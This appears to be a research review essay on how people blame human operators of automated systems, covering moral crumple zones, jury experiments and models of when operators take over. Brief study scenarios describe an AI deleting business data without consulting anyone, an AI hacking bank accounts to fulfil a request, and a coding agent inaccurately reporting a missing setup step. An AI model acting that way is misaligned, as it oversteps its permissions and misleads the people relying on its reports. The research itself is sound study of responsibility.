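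This choice has a large effect on the operator's share. Suppose people had rated the car and the company separately and given each of them 59.5 for the missed intervention. Hank's rating would still be 70, but his share of the total would fall from 54% to 37%. People might well give each party a lower rating if both were listed, so the real figure is probably between the two. The operator's own rating is safer to compare across studies because it depends less directly on how many other parties the researchers included.

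A court cannot make software pay, so someone else has to bear the blame people would have put on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives that blame when the software is generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user who had prompted the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system.

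Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. They disagreed about how separate the AI was from the company. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35%, reasoning that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed that.

Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors in the manuscript case had begun with the same division, and each dealt with the AI's 15% differently:

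| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original division, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, after the change | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, after the change | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, after the change | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all the AI's fault to the company. The second scaled everyone up in proportion. If the AI had a% of the fault and another party had s%, proportional scaling gives that party

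100 × s / (100 − a)

so the user's 35% becomes 35 × 100/85, or about 41%. The third juror gave the victim and the user more than their proportional shares and gave the company less than it had at the start.

Nguyen and colleagues call it leakage when the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user. If the company ought to absorb all of the AI's fault, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 divisions of fault that had assigned some to the AI (73%). If proportional scaling is fair, it occurred in 26 of 95 (27%). The larger figure depends on the view that a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee. Even the smaller figure may include some noise, because people change their answers a little when asked again, and no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

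An AI user is not always an operator, since someone can prompt a system without supervising it. But the experiment is a reason to be cautious about the robocar's 57 points, because people could assign part of that blame to the human if they had to choose among parties who can pay.

### Departing from what people expect

People also seem to blame whoever departs from the behaviour they regard as normal. This fits Meier and colleagues' results and the bad intervention, where the car was on a safe course and Hank changed it. It could explain why people sometimes blame a human more for not acting than for acting.

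*AI in the Sky* (2019) reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk. An AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot decided whether to launch the missile or cancel the strike. People blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching. This is the reverse of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. A likely reason is that people expect a pilot to carry out the mission, so cancelling is the choice he would have to justify.

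If that is right, which mistake brings an operator more blame depends on what people think her job is. At level 2, a driver who does nothing while the car drifts into a barrier has clearly failed to do her job. At level 3, people may blame a driver more for grabbing the wheel without being asked than for trusting the system a second too long.

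## Why are operators blamed for failures they could hardly prevent?

Hank, the backup driver in the stories about the robocar, could have changed lanes and decided not to. Many real operators have much less time or information, but people often blame them anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, but this protects the technology at the operator's expense. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of people and AI, researchers have explored this idea since the 1980s.

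### The accidents behind the idea

Elish drew the idea from two accidents. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission later described problems throughout the system, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

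In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which is how pilots recover from a stall, the warning came back. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. CNN didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

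Elish then applied the idea to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's original automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Soon after the crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, who had been looking down, could face charges.

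The operators made different mistakes. At Three Mile Island they intervened wrongly, switching off pumps that were working properly. The Air France pilots tried to save the plane and failed, and the Uber driver did not intervene in time. They also had different amounts of control. The Uber driver is the weakest example of an operator with little control, because watching the road was her job and she may have been looking at her phone. Elish accepts that operators' actions contributed to these accidents, but objects that the designers, managers and regulators who shaped those actions received too little attention.

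She attributes this blame partly to US certification standards. As she describes them, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the machine is not at fault under the standards, so the failure is treated as the pilot's.

Elish does not think operators are blamed for the failures of every automated system. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians had entered commands incorrectly, but the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiry, and the technicians could not have known at the time that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicised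 accidents, while people are still working out the causes.

She chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators receive too much blame, or why. Psychologists have since tested parts of the idea with written stories.

### Less able to act, and blamed more

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) wrote five versions of a story about a driver called Robyn. In each, the car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it encounters an unfamiliar situation and prompts Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. Robyn is watching the road in one version and distracted in the other four, either by choice (looking for a podcast, reading the news) or by a wandering mind (thinking about dinner, daydreaming about a holiday).

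The researchers recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each person read one version and rated how aware Robyn was of the situation, how able Robyn was to take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were. The researchers deliberately used "responsible" in a broad sense that covered causal and legal responsibility as well as blame.

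In simplified form, the statistical model for responsibility was

responsibility = a + c × distraction + b₁ × awareness + b₂ × ability + …

If people excuse drivers who are unable to act, b₂ should be clearly above zero. The estimate was 0.07, so people would assign only 3.5 points more responsibility to a driver they considered 50 points more able. The 99% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.23, so the true difference could be zero, or as much as 11 or 12 points.

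The published coefficients also imply average differences between distracted and attentive drivers:

| Rating out of 100 | Distracted drivers compared with attentive ones |
|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | About 46 points lower |
| Ability to take control | About 35 points lower |
| Driver's responsibility | About 13 points higher |

The coefficient for distraction, c, was 10.2. Beckers and colleagues coded attentive drivers as −1 and distracted ones as ½, so the direct difference in blame is 1.5 × 10.2, or about 15 points. The small effects of awareness and ability reduce the total difference to 13. The interval for c only just excludes zero, so the increase in blame is much less certain than the fall in perceived ability.

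People held the driver far more responsible than anyone else. In the model, the car received about 65 points less than Robyn and the manufacturer about 56 points less, and neither received noticeably more when Robyn was distracted. Beckers and colleagues call this a culpability gap, because the driver receives most of the blame even though their reduced ability to prevent the crash may make that unreasonable. They illustrate the gap with a graph on which a driver's score for responsibility should not exceed their score for ability. This comparison can only be a rough guide, since the two scales measure different things.

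The gap could exist even if people considered what Robyn could do. Distraction made Robyn less able to act, but someone who thinks it was careless to go looking for a podcast may blame Robyn for that decision rather than for the slow reaction. This view seems reasonable, but it fits a wandering mind less well, because people rarely decide to daydream. Readers still blamed the two kinds of distraction about equally.

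People may also blame drivers because they overestimate what drivers can do after a long period of automation. The model implies that people rated an attentive Robyn's ability to take control at about 75 out of 100, so most of them presumably thought the crash was avoidable. Few of them had much relevant experience, as 201 of the original 250 never or only rarely drove a car with partial automation.

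### An override that nobody can use

Because a distracted driver is both less able to act and more at fault, ability and fault are hard to separate. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) instead studied the effect of a manual mode, a setting that returns control to the person. People held someone more responsible for the AI's mistake when they knew that person could in theory have taken control, even if the person lacked the time or ability to do so. According to ACSH's *The Illusion of Control*, the scenarios covered self-driving cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and financial planning.

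People nevertheless want the manual mode. Arnestad and colleagues offered 97 Americans a choice between two self-driving cars, one of which had a manual override and cost 10% more. The participants preferred the car with the override, even though they had been told the automated mode performed better.

These experiments fit Elish's idea more closely than the stories about Robyn do, because the manual mode adds to a person's blame without giving them any useful control. But readers may have inferred from the manual mode that the person chose to use the automatic one. Even if readers blamed a surgeon more because the robot had an override, they could still put most of the blame on the hospital or the manufacturer.

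### Dropping the ball

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery gave 30 jury-eligible Americans 16 short accident reports each. In every report, an AI told the driver to take over, and the car later crashed. Participants marked who was at fault on a single scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), with 50 meaning equal fault.

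The average answer was 12.5, about two and a half standard deviations from the midpoint. Researchers usually call 0.8 standard deviations a large effect. Two more groups of 30 used scales with a different party at the other end. The average was 12.5 when that party was the AI's developers and 15.4 when it was the company. Avery calls the tendency to blame the person who receives control "fumble bias".

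The overall averages combine very different accidents, however. In half of the reports, the driver had been at the wheel for ten minutes or more, and in one for an hour. Someone who hits another vehicle while changing lanes an hour after taking over has probably made an ordinary driving mistake, and it isn't biased to say so. Avery published the average for each report, so they can be grouped:

| Accident | Driver or AI | Driver or developers | Driver or company |
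|---|---|---|---|
| Driver at the wheel for at least ten minutes | 8.5 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Crash shortly after the takeover, in light congestion | 13.0 | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| Crash within about a minute of the takeover, in heavy rain | 20.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

People did make some allowance for a lack of time. They blamed the driver least when the AI had been driving for hours and gave up control in a downpour moments before the crash. Even then, they put more fault on the driver, with averages of 27, 36 and 33 for that report. But they made no allowance for a lack of practice. They blamed drivers whose AI asked them to take over less than once a month about as much as drivers whose AI asked a couple of times per trip.

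The single scale probably exaggerates how strongly people condemned the driver, because it didn't let them rate both parties as blameless. Avery asked another 35 people to rate the driver and the AI (including its makers) separately. Their average rating for whether each had violated norms was 52 for the driver and 29 for the AI, where 50 meant "unsure". People still thought worse of the driver, but on average they weren't sure the driver had done anything wrong.

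Other evidence suggests that the type of scale matters. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blamed an AI more if they thought it had a human-like mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, they also blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party independently.

Avery's other experiment has a better comparison because one version replaces the machine with a person. He told 130 people about a judge who set bail of $40,000 for a young Black man, when $5,000 might have been more usual. The judge had followed a recommendation from an AI in one version and from a human expert in the other. The charges were later dropped, and researchers suspected racial bias. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 for the judge to 100 for the adviser, and the average was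 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the expert. People put relatively more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was a machine. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, much smaller than the car results suggest.

A single scale cannot show whether people blamed the judge more or the adviser less. The stories about Hank suggest that they blamed the adviser less, because people blamed Hank almost equally for missing a machine's mistake and a human's, but blamed a machine less when it had a human backup. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) also used bail decisions, in two experiments with 200 people each, and found that people blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same task. People therefore seem to blame a machine less than a human only when there is a human working with it whom they can blame.

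### What observers are thinking

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people blame operators so much. Observers may imagine what the operator could have done differently, such as grabbing the wheel, and this is easy to do when the machine has an override. They may see the operator as a cause of the accident. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests that an operator's failure to intervene is often the contribution that observers notice most easily. Or they may think that anyone who uses a partly automated car should foresee that it could fail. The three sets of experiments provide different evidence on each:

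| Explanation | Beckers and colleagues | Arnestad and colleagues | Avery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator could have acted differently | Measured perceived ability, but not whether people imagined alternatives | Tested | Not measured |
| The operator caused the harm | Not measured separately from other kinds of responsibility | Tested | Asked who caused the accident; answers closely matched those on fault |
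| The operator should have foreseen the failure | Appeared in people's comments, but not measured | Not one of the two explanations tested | Not measured |

Arnestad and colleagues examined whether a manual mode might increase blame by leading people to imagine alternatives or by affecting what they see as the cause. This is the most direct evidence on the reasons, but such intermediate steps, called mediators, are hard to establish because people may decide who is to blame first and then look for a cause. Avery describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her with none when she needs one. Only the assistants were allowed to take pens. People said that the professor, but not the assistant, had caused the problem.

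There is much weaker evidence that foreseeability explains the blame. Many people in Beckers and colleagues' study wrote that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have supervised it, or that the manual made the driver's duties clear. These could be their real reasons for blaming Robyn or justifications they thought of afterwards. People also don't always expect the human to foresee more than the machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to generate money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 68 and the user's at 38. But the user had made an innocent request and had not agreed to watch for mistakes.

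Avery prefers a different explanation, that people look for someone capable of acting morally and find only the operator. In the bail experiment, people rated the judge's moral capacity at 63, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they put more fault on whoever they rated higher. The relationship was weak, with fault rising about one point for every ten points of moral capacity. Avery did not vary moral capacity separately, so something else about the machine could explain the result.

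People may also not know how hard it is to supervise a machine. Avery repeated the AI version of the bail story with 80 people and gave half of them a few paragraphs of research on the subject. The average was 38 among those who didn't get the research, again putting more fault on the judge, and 49 among those who did, which is almost exactly equal fault. But the text was heavily one-sided. Participants read that the system's design "sets the human up for failure" and that hardly any judge would have caught the mistake, so some may just have accepted the text's conclusion.

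### How far the crumple zone holds up

The experiments support Elish's claim that people blame operators for failures they had little chance of preventing, and Arnestad and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. The experiments offer less support for her claim that blaming the operator protects the technology. As Avery points out, ordinary readers have no reason to protect a carmaker or a bail algorithm. Organisations involved in a real accident often have a reason to protect the technology, and they can influence how the accident is reported. Much of the early news coverage of Three Mile Island, for example, was based on press releases from the plant's management and its regulator. The experiments, in which volunteers read a short story, leave out that kind of influence.

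People do not always blame the human most. Liu and Du found that people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human, although only one party was at fault in each of their stories. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports that when a delegated task went badly, people judged the delegator less harshly if the task had been given to a machine rather than to another person. Someone who hands over a task completely may have no chance to intervene, whereas an operator is there to intervene. This could explain why a machine protects delegators from blame but exposes operators to it, but no experiment here compared the two directly.

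These results also may not carry over well to a trial, where jurors hear evidence about reaction times, software and the design of the controls, and discuss it with each other. Avery's bail result suggests that expert testimony could help an operator. But he also warns that discussion can push groups towards more extreme views, which could leave the operator worse off.

Having an override puts an operator at risk of blame even when using it could not prevent the failure. Suppose the driver at the roadworks has only half a second before her car reaches the barrier. She cannot steer clear in that time, but people who hear about the crash will know she had a steering wheel, and will probably blame her more than if the car had no controls.

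## Can it pay an operator to leave the system in control?

A driver half a second from the barrier has too little time to make a real choice about taking over. When an operator has more time, the choice that is safest for other people may not be the best one for her. If she expects a heavier penalty for a crash after she takes over than for one she failed to prevent, she may be better off leaving the failing system in control.

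A small model can illustrate when this happens. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to real operators.

### Preventing harm and avoiding penalties

Suppose an operator at a remote desk supervises a delivery robot. The robot has started to cross a road and a van is coming. The robot may stop in time or it may not. The operator can take over and reverse it, but her video arrives with a slight delay and she could back it into a pedestrian. Her decision depends on five quantities:

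| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance of harm if the robot keeps control |
| q | Chance of harm if she takes over |
| M | Her penalty for a missed intervention |
| B | Her penalty if harm follows a takeover |
| k | What taking over costs her even if all goes well, such as a delay or having to explain a false alarm |

An operator who only wants to prevent harm takes over whenever q is below p. One who only wants to avoid penalties compares an expected penalty of pM for staying out with qB + k for taking over. She takes over when qB + k is smaller, which is when

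q < p(M/B) − k/B

Suppose p is 0.5, M is 60, B is 100 and k is 5. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05, or 0.25. If q is 0.4, taking over would cut the chance of harm from 50% to 40% but raise her expected penalty from 30 to 45, so she leaves the robot in control. She does the same for any q between 0.25 and 0.5, even though taking over would make harm less likely. Most of the distortion comes from the unequal penalties, since the threshold would still be only 0.3 if k were zero.

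Fear of blame can also make the operator take over too readily. If M is 100, B is 60 and k is zero, the threshold rises to 0.83. With q at 0.7, she takes over because this lowers her expected penalty from 50 to 42, even though it raises the chance of harm from 50% to 70%.

Making every penalty harsher would help little. In the original example, doubling both M and B raises the threshold only from 0.25 to 0.275, because the ratio between them stays the same.

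### Waiting while the danger grows

Most failures unfold over time, so the operator can reconsider along the way. The table uses the original penalties (M = 60, B = 100, k = 5) and shows what happens as the robot's position gets worse.

| | Chance of harm if the robot keeps control | Chance of harm if she takes over | Expected penalty for staying out | Expected penalty for taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
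| The robot starts to cross | 25% | 12% | 15 | 17 |
| The van fails to slow down | 60% | 35% | 36 | 40 |
| The van is almost there | 90% | 70% | 54 | 75 |

Taking over would reduce harm at every point, but an operator who is protecting herself never does it, and her reason changes along the way. When the robot starts to cross, only k keeps her from taking over, because her expected penalty without it would be 12 if she took over and 15 if she didn't. By the time the van is almost there, k hardly matters, because a takeover is so likely to end badly that the heavier penalty for a failed one is enough to deter her. A minor inconvenience can therefore stop her from acting at the start, and by waiting she gains a much stronger selfish reason to do nothing.

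She might tell herself she is only waiting for a clearer view. Suppose the danger will either grow to 60% or pass completely. Since the initial chance of harm is 25%, the danger must grow in about 42% of cases. If she waits and takes over only in those cases, when taking over leaves a 35% chance of harm, the overall chance of harm is 0.42 × 0.35, or about 15%, compared with 12% if she takes over immediately.

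She is probably less passive near the end than the table suggests, because the table keeps B at 100 throughout. B covers failed rescues as well as bad interventions, and people who can see that the van was about to hit the robot may forgive a failed rescue. If the blame is 40 for a failed rescue and 100 for a bad intervention, and the proportion of harmful takeovers that are failed rescues equals p, B falls from 85 to 64 to 46 as the danger grows. She still stays out at the start, though very narrowly, but takes over when the van fails to slow down. She has waited until she has a good excuse to act, and by then a takeover is almost three times as likely to end in harm.

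### Which operators the model fits

A driver has more to lose than a remote operator does, because the crash may kill her. Let D be the cost to her of the harm itself, whoever was in control. It adds to both penalties, so the rule becomes

q < p(M + D)/(B + D) − k/(B + D)

If D is 1,000 and the other numbers match the original example, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.48, close to the 0.5 that would minimise harm. D can also stand for how much she cares about other people, so a conscientious remote operator may behave like the driver. The model's prediction is strongest for remote operators and office workers, who are physically safe and may never meet the person they harm.

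Some evidence suggests that distance matters. According to AEROSPACE's *Remote pilots and ‘shared fates’*, accident reports on uncrewed aircraft describe remote pilots who had a disconnected attitude to the aircraft's safety and made needlessly risky manoeuvres. That would fit a low D. But flying recklessly is different from leaving a failing machine in control, and a pilot can be careless without thinking about blame.

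The model also assumes the operator knows p and q. In practice she has to guess, and a wrong guess can look just like self-protection. If she puts p at 0.25 when it is really 0.5, and q is 0.3, she will leave the robot alone even if she cares only about preventing harm. Most of the drivers who crashed on the test track seem to have made this kind of mistake, since they expected the car to cope. Hardly anyone multiplies probabilities by penalties in three seconds, so the model is more plausible as a description of habits that operators form in advance, such as taking over only when they are certain.

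The penalties are just as hard to estimate. An operator could lose her job, licence, money or freedom, and how much she loses depends on her employer, on liability rules and on whether anyone traces the harm to her decision. Blame ratings don't measure these losses. Using the ratings for Hank and the robocar as penalties would make M/B about 0.84, a fairly mild distortion, but the true ratio could be much higher or lower.

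### Takeover models without blame

Engineers have published more elaborate models of when a person should take control. These models include penalties for things like effort, delay and harm, but none for being the person in charge when harm occurs.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. A designer estimates how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, weights those mistakes by how bad they are and how common failures are, and chooses whichever has the better expected result. The rule treats a given mistake as equally bad whether the person or the machine makes it. That is reasonable for a designer, but for an operator who expects blame, how bad a mistake is also depends on who was in control.

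Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, treat the takeover as a game in which the human and the machine try to minimise one shared total cost. An attempt to override the machine may fail, for example because the controls respond slowly. If the machine hasn't asked to hand over, the human should override it only when

expected saving ≥ cost of taking over ÷ chance that the attempt succeeds

If taking over costs 5 and attempts succeed half the time, the expected saving has to be at least 10 to justify an attempt. This cost represents mental load, switching attention and the risk of the transition. Because the two players share every cost, the human can never gain by letting the machine cause harm that falls on others. In an earlier version, *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) add a variant in which the human and the machine have somewhat different objectives. An operator's expected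 blame could fit into that variant, but they describe the differences only as deviations in the human's intent.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study AI agents whose errors tend to cluster. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, even though an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing after inspecting code that contained the step. Yan and colleagues compared statistical models on two collections of agent records, and the models that included earlier errors predicted later ones better. Their analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that p might climb as it does in the robot example because an agent that has just made a mistake may be more likely to make another.

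They then simulated a project that either a human or an AI could run, and trained a program by trial and error to decide when to switch between them. While the human is in control, the program also decides how carefully to check the AI's work. Its score rewards the quality of the project and subtracts the costs of running it, checking it, handing it over and letting it become unstable. Yan and colleagues varied the fixed cost of human control and retrained the program each time. In runs that began with the AI in control, the results were:

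| Fixed cost of human control | Time under human control | Average number of incidents | Runs with at least three incidents close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the baseline | 76.0% | 5.05 | 36.7% |
| Baseline | 46.4% | 5.40 | 45.9% |
| 1.25 times the baseline | 13.7% | 6.20 | 57.4% |

Raising the cost of human control therefore produced more incidents. This follows partly from the simulation's assumption that human checking makes errors less likely to spread. The program's overall score may not be worse, because the extra incidents came with savings on human work. If an operator left an AI in control to avoid blame, that could also lead to extra incidents, but only she would benefit.

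A charge for each handover had a different effect, which depended on who started in control. When Yan and colleagues quadrupled the charge, time under human control barely changed in runs that began with the AI, but it rose from 58.1% to 82.5% in runs that began with the human. The charge applied in both directions, so it also discouraged the human from giving control back. In the robot example, k applies only to taking over, so it always favours leaving the robot in control. An operator who expects trouble over any handover, including one back to the machine, might keep control for too long.

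Yan and colleagues' program chooses how urgently to seek a switch, which then happens after a random wait. They exclude emergencies that need an immediate override, so their results apply better to an agent working through a long task than to a car approaching a barrier.

### When the machine only advises

The same reasoning applies when people can either accept a machine's answer or work out their own. If the two penalties in the robot example are equal, the operator's rule becomes q < p − k/M. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) arrive at an equivalent rule for AI advice, where k is the effort of solving the problem and M is the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. If k is 5 and M is 100, a rational person accepts the AI's answer unless her own chance of error is more than 5 percentage points lower than the AI's. She may therefore rely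 on a machine that is less accurate than she is because solving the problem herself takes effort.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay would change this. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion for each, and divided them into three groups of 60:

| Pay | Accepted the AI's suggestion | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6p for each correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% |
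| 3p, plus 3p for solving it themselves | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

A bonus of a few pence had a very large effect on whether people accepted the AI's suggestion but almost no effect on how often they were right. Accuracy differed by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and groups of 60 are normally too small to detect a difference of that size. One reason accuracy changed so little is that many people chose to solve the problem themselves, collected the bonus and gave the AI's answer anyway. This happened at a rate of 45% when the bonus was always available and 17% when there was no bonus. The experiment shows that people adjust how much they rely on a machine to what they stand to gain, but the gain was money and nobody risked blame.

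McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, come closest to putting blame into a model. Their example is a judge who decides whether to release a defendant on bail after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The judge bears one loss for jailing someone who would have behaved and another for releasing someone who goes on to offend. She bears an extra loss if her mistake also went against the algorithm, because she fears repercussions or an audit. When the algorithm recommends jail, she releases the defendant only if she thinks the chance of a bad outcome is no higher than

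loss from jailing wrongly ÷ (loss from jailing wrongly + loss from releasing wrongly + extra loss)

If the two ordinary losses are 50 each and there is no extra loss, the judge releases anyone whose risk is 50% or less. An extra loss of 50 lowers the limit to 33%, so she jails a defendant whose risk she puts at 40%, only because the algorithm recommended jail. In the robot example, B exceeds M in much the same way.

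However, a judge's decision differs from taking over a running system, because nothing happens to the defendant until she decides, and there is no handover that she could get wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for another motive, that people dislike losses more after departing from a default, which could affect even a judge who didn't fear criticism. They assume the extra loss to work out its consequences, so their model can't show that real judges experience it.

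Tennis officials' calls provide some evidence from real decisions that people shift their thresholds when one kind of mistake starts to cause more trouble than another. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studies the 2006 introduction of Hawk-Eye, a camera system that lets players challenge a call and have it publicly overturned. If officials wrongly call a ball in during a rally, the correction settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument.

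Almog and colleagues compared 109 matches before the change with 589 after it, using Hawk-Eye's records of where each ball landed. For balls landing within 20 millimetres of the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. After Hawk-Eye exposed a mistake, officials also became more reluctant to repeat that kind of mistake later in the same match.

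Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the change. Officials may also have wanted to avoid disrupting the match as much as to avoid criticism. But they make these calls in a fraction of a second, which suggests that the consequences of each mistake can shape a person's habits even when the decision is too fast for deliberate thought.

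## Does expecting blame change what people do?

Tennis officials changed their calls once one kind of mistake became more awkward than the other, but they weren't supervising a machine. A direct test would put operators in charge of a failing system, lead some to expect more blame for taking over and others to expect more for leaving it alone, and compare how often each group took over. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

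The existing evidence is indirect. It comes from people imagining a takeover or deciding about a vaccine, and from experiments in which they divided money or checked a computer's advice. Expecting blame seems to make people less likely to act in some of these situations and more likely to act in others.

### Imagining a takeover

Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, studied whether people say they would take over. A level 3 car may give its driver ten seconds to respond to a takeover request, and it is unclear who would be liable for a crash during those seconds. Ju and Kim were concerned that a driver who takes the wheel early might take on liability she could have avoided by waiting.

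They asked 500 South Korean students to imagine a car approaching a fork at 100 km/h, too fast to stop. One road leads over a cliff, and a group of pedestrians blocks the other. The car announces which road it will take. The driver can leave the car in control, or take over and choose either road. Half the students first watched videos of a simulated drive, and the rest only read a description. The numbers below combine both groups and are calculated from the published percentages.

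| Road the car has chosen | Left the car in control | Took over and followed the same road | Took over and followed the other road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the cliff, killing the driver | 59 | 202 | 239 |
| Into the pedestrians | 203 | 106 | 191 |

Altogether, 88% of the students would take over if the car was going to kill them, but only 59% if it was going to kill the pedestrians. Self-preservation explains some of this difference, but not why anyone would take over and then follow the road the car had chosen, since the same people would die either way. Of the 309 students who chose the car's road when it led to the pedestrians, about two-thirds left the car in control. Of the 261 who chose it when it led to the cliff, only 23% did.

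A wish to avoid blame would produce this pattern, because people would condemn a driver who steered into pedestrians but not one who drove over a cliff to save them. Guilt would produce it too, because many people would find it worse to steer into a crowd themselves even if nobody found out.

Ju and Kim also asked who is responsible when the driver and the car disagree and an accident follows. Of the students who let the car hit the pedestrians, 56% said the driver, compared with 52% of those who took over, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap might have been larger if fear of blame had kept many students from taking over, but the question asked for their own opinion, and a person can think the car is responsible while expecting others to blame the driver.

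The survey has other limits. Nobody faced a real deadline, and everyone answered the question about the cliff first. Every option led to at least one death, whereas the operator of a failing system can often hope to prevent any harm.

### Vaccines

Omission bias can affect people's own choices as well as their judgements of others, leading them to allow a large harm rather than cause a smaller one. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, described to 53 students a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would protect everyone from the disease, but its side effects would kill some children. The students each stated the highest death rate from side effects at which they thought the government should still make the vaccine compulsory.

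Only 9% of the students would accept a vaccine that killed 9 in 10,000 children, though it would still save one life on balance. Another 57% set their limit between 1 and 8 deaths per 10,000, and 23% would accept none. A student with a limit of 5 would reject a vaccine that killed 6, even though 4 more children in every 10,000 would die without it.

When the vaccine could kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, the proportion of students willing to accept 9 deaths rose sharply, to 47%. The students apparently objected mainly to creating new victims. A bad intervention can also create a new victim, though a failed rescue may not.

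Some of the reluctance came not from omission bias but from students' belief that the government had no right to make anyone have a vaccine. Ritov and Baron say that most people in their experiments showed no bias, but they think the minority who did was large enough to influence public policy.

The students' reluctance may have had nothing to do with blame. In earlier experiments, summarised by Ritov and Baron, Spranca, Minsk and Baron asked people more directly about their motives. People chose between a disease with a 20% chance of killing the patient and a treatment with a 15% chance. In 13% of cases, they rejected the treatment and said they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the treatment was the more dangerous option, they chose it in only 2% of cases.

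The result was equally strong when people imagined being a doctor, a public-health official or a patient deciding for himself. The patient has little reason to fear other people's criticism, so fear of blame may not explain the result. People may dislike feeling responsible for a death even if nobody would blame them.

Uncertainty can also make people reluctant to act. In another experiment, Ritov and Baron told people that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine but that no available test could identify them. The overall risk was unchanged, yet people became more reluctant to vaccinate. Ritov and Baron suggest that people who notice a gap in their knowledge want to fill it before they act, even when they can't. An operator who doesn't understand what her system is doing may wait for the same reason.

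Outside the laboratory, penalties sometimes favour inaction as well. The Sabin polio vaccine occasionally causes polio, and the Salk vaccine sometimes fails to prevent it. According to Ritov and Baron, the producer of the Sabin vaccine had been liable for the cases it caused, but nobody had sued the producer of the Salk vaccine. They also mention the argument that officials shouldn't seed a hurricane to reduce its damage, because the storm would then hurt different people and the officials would be responsible to them. In cases like these, omission bias and self-protection lead to the same choice, so the choice doesn't show which one motivated it.

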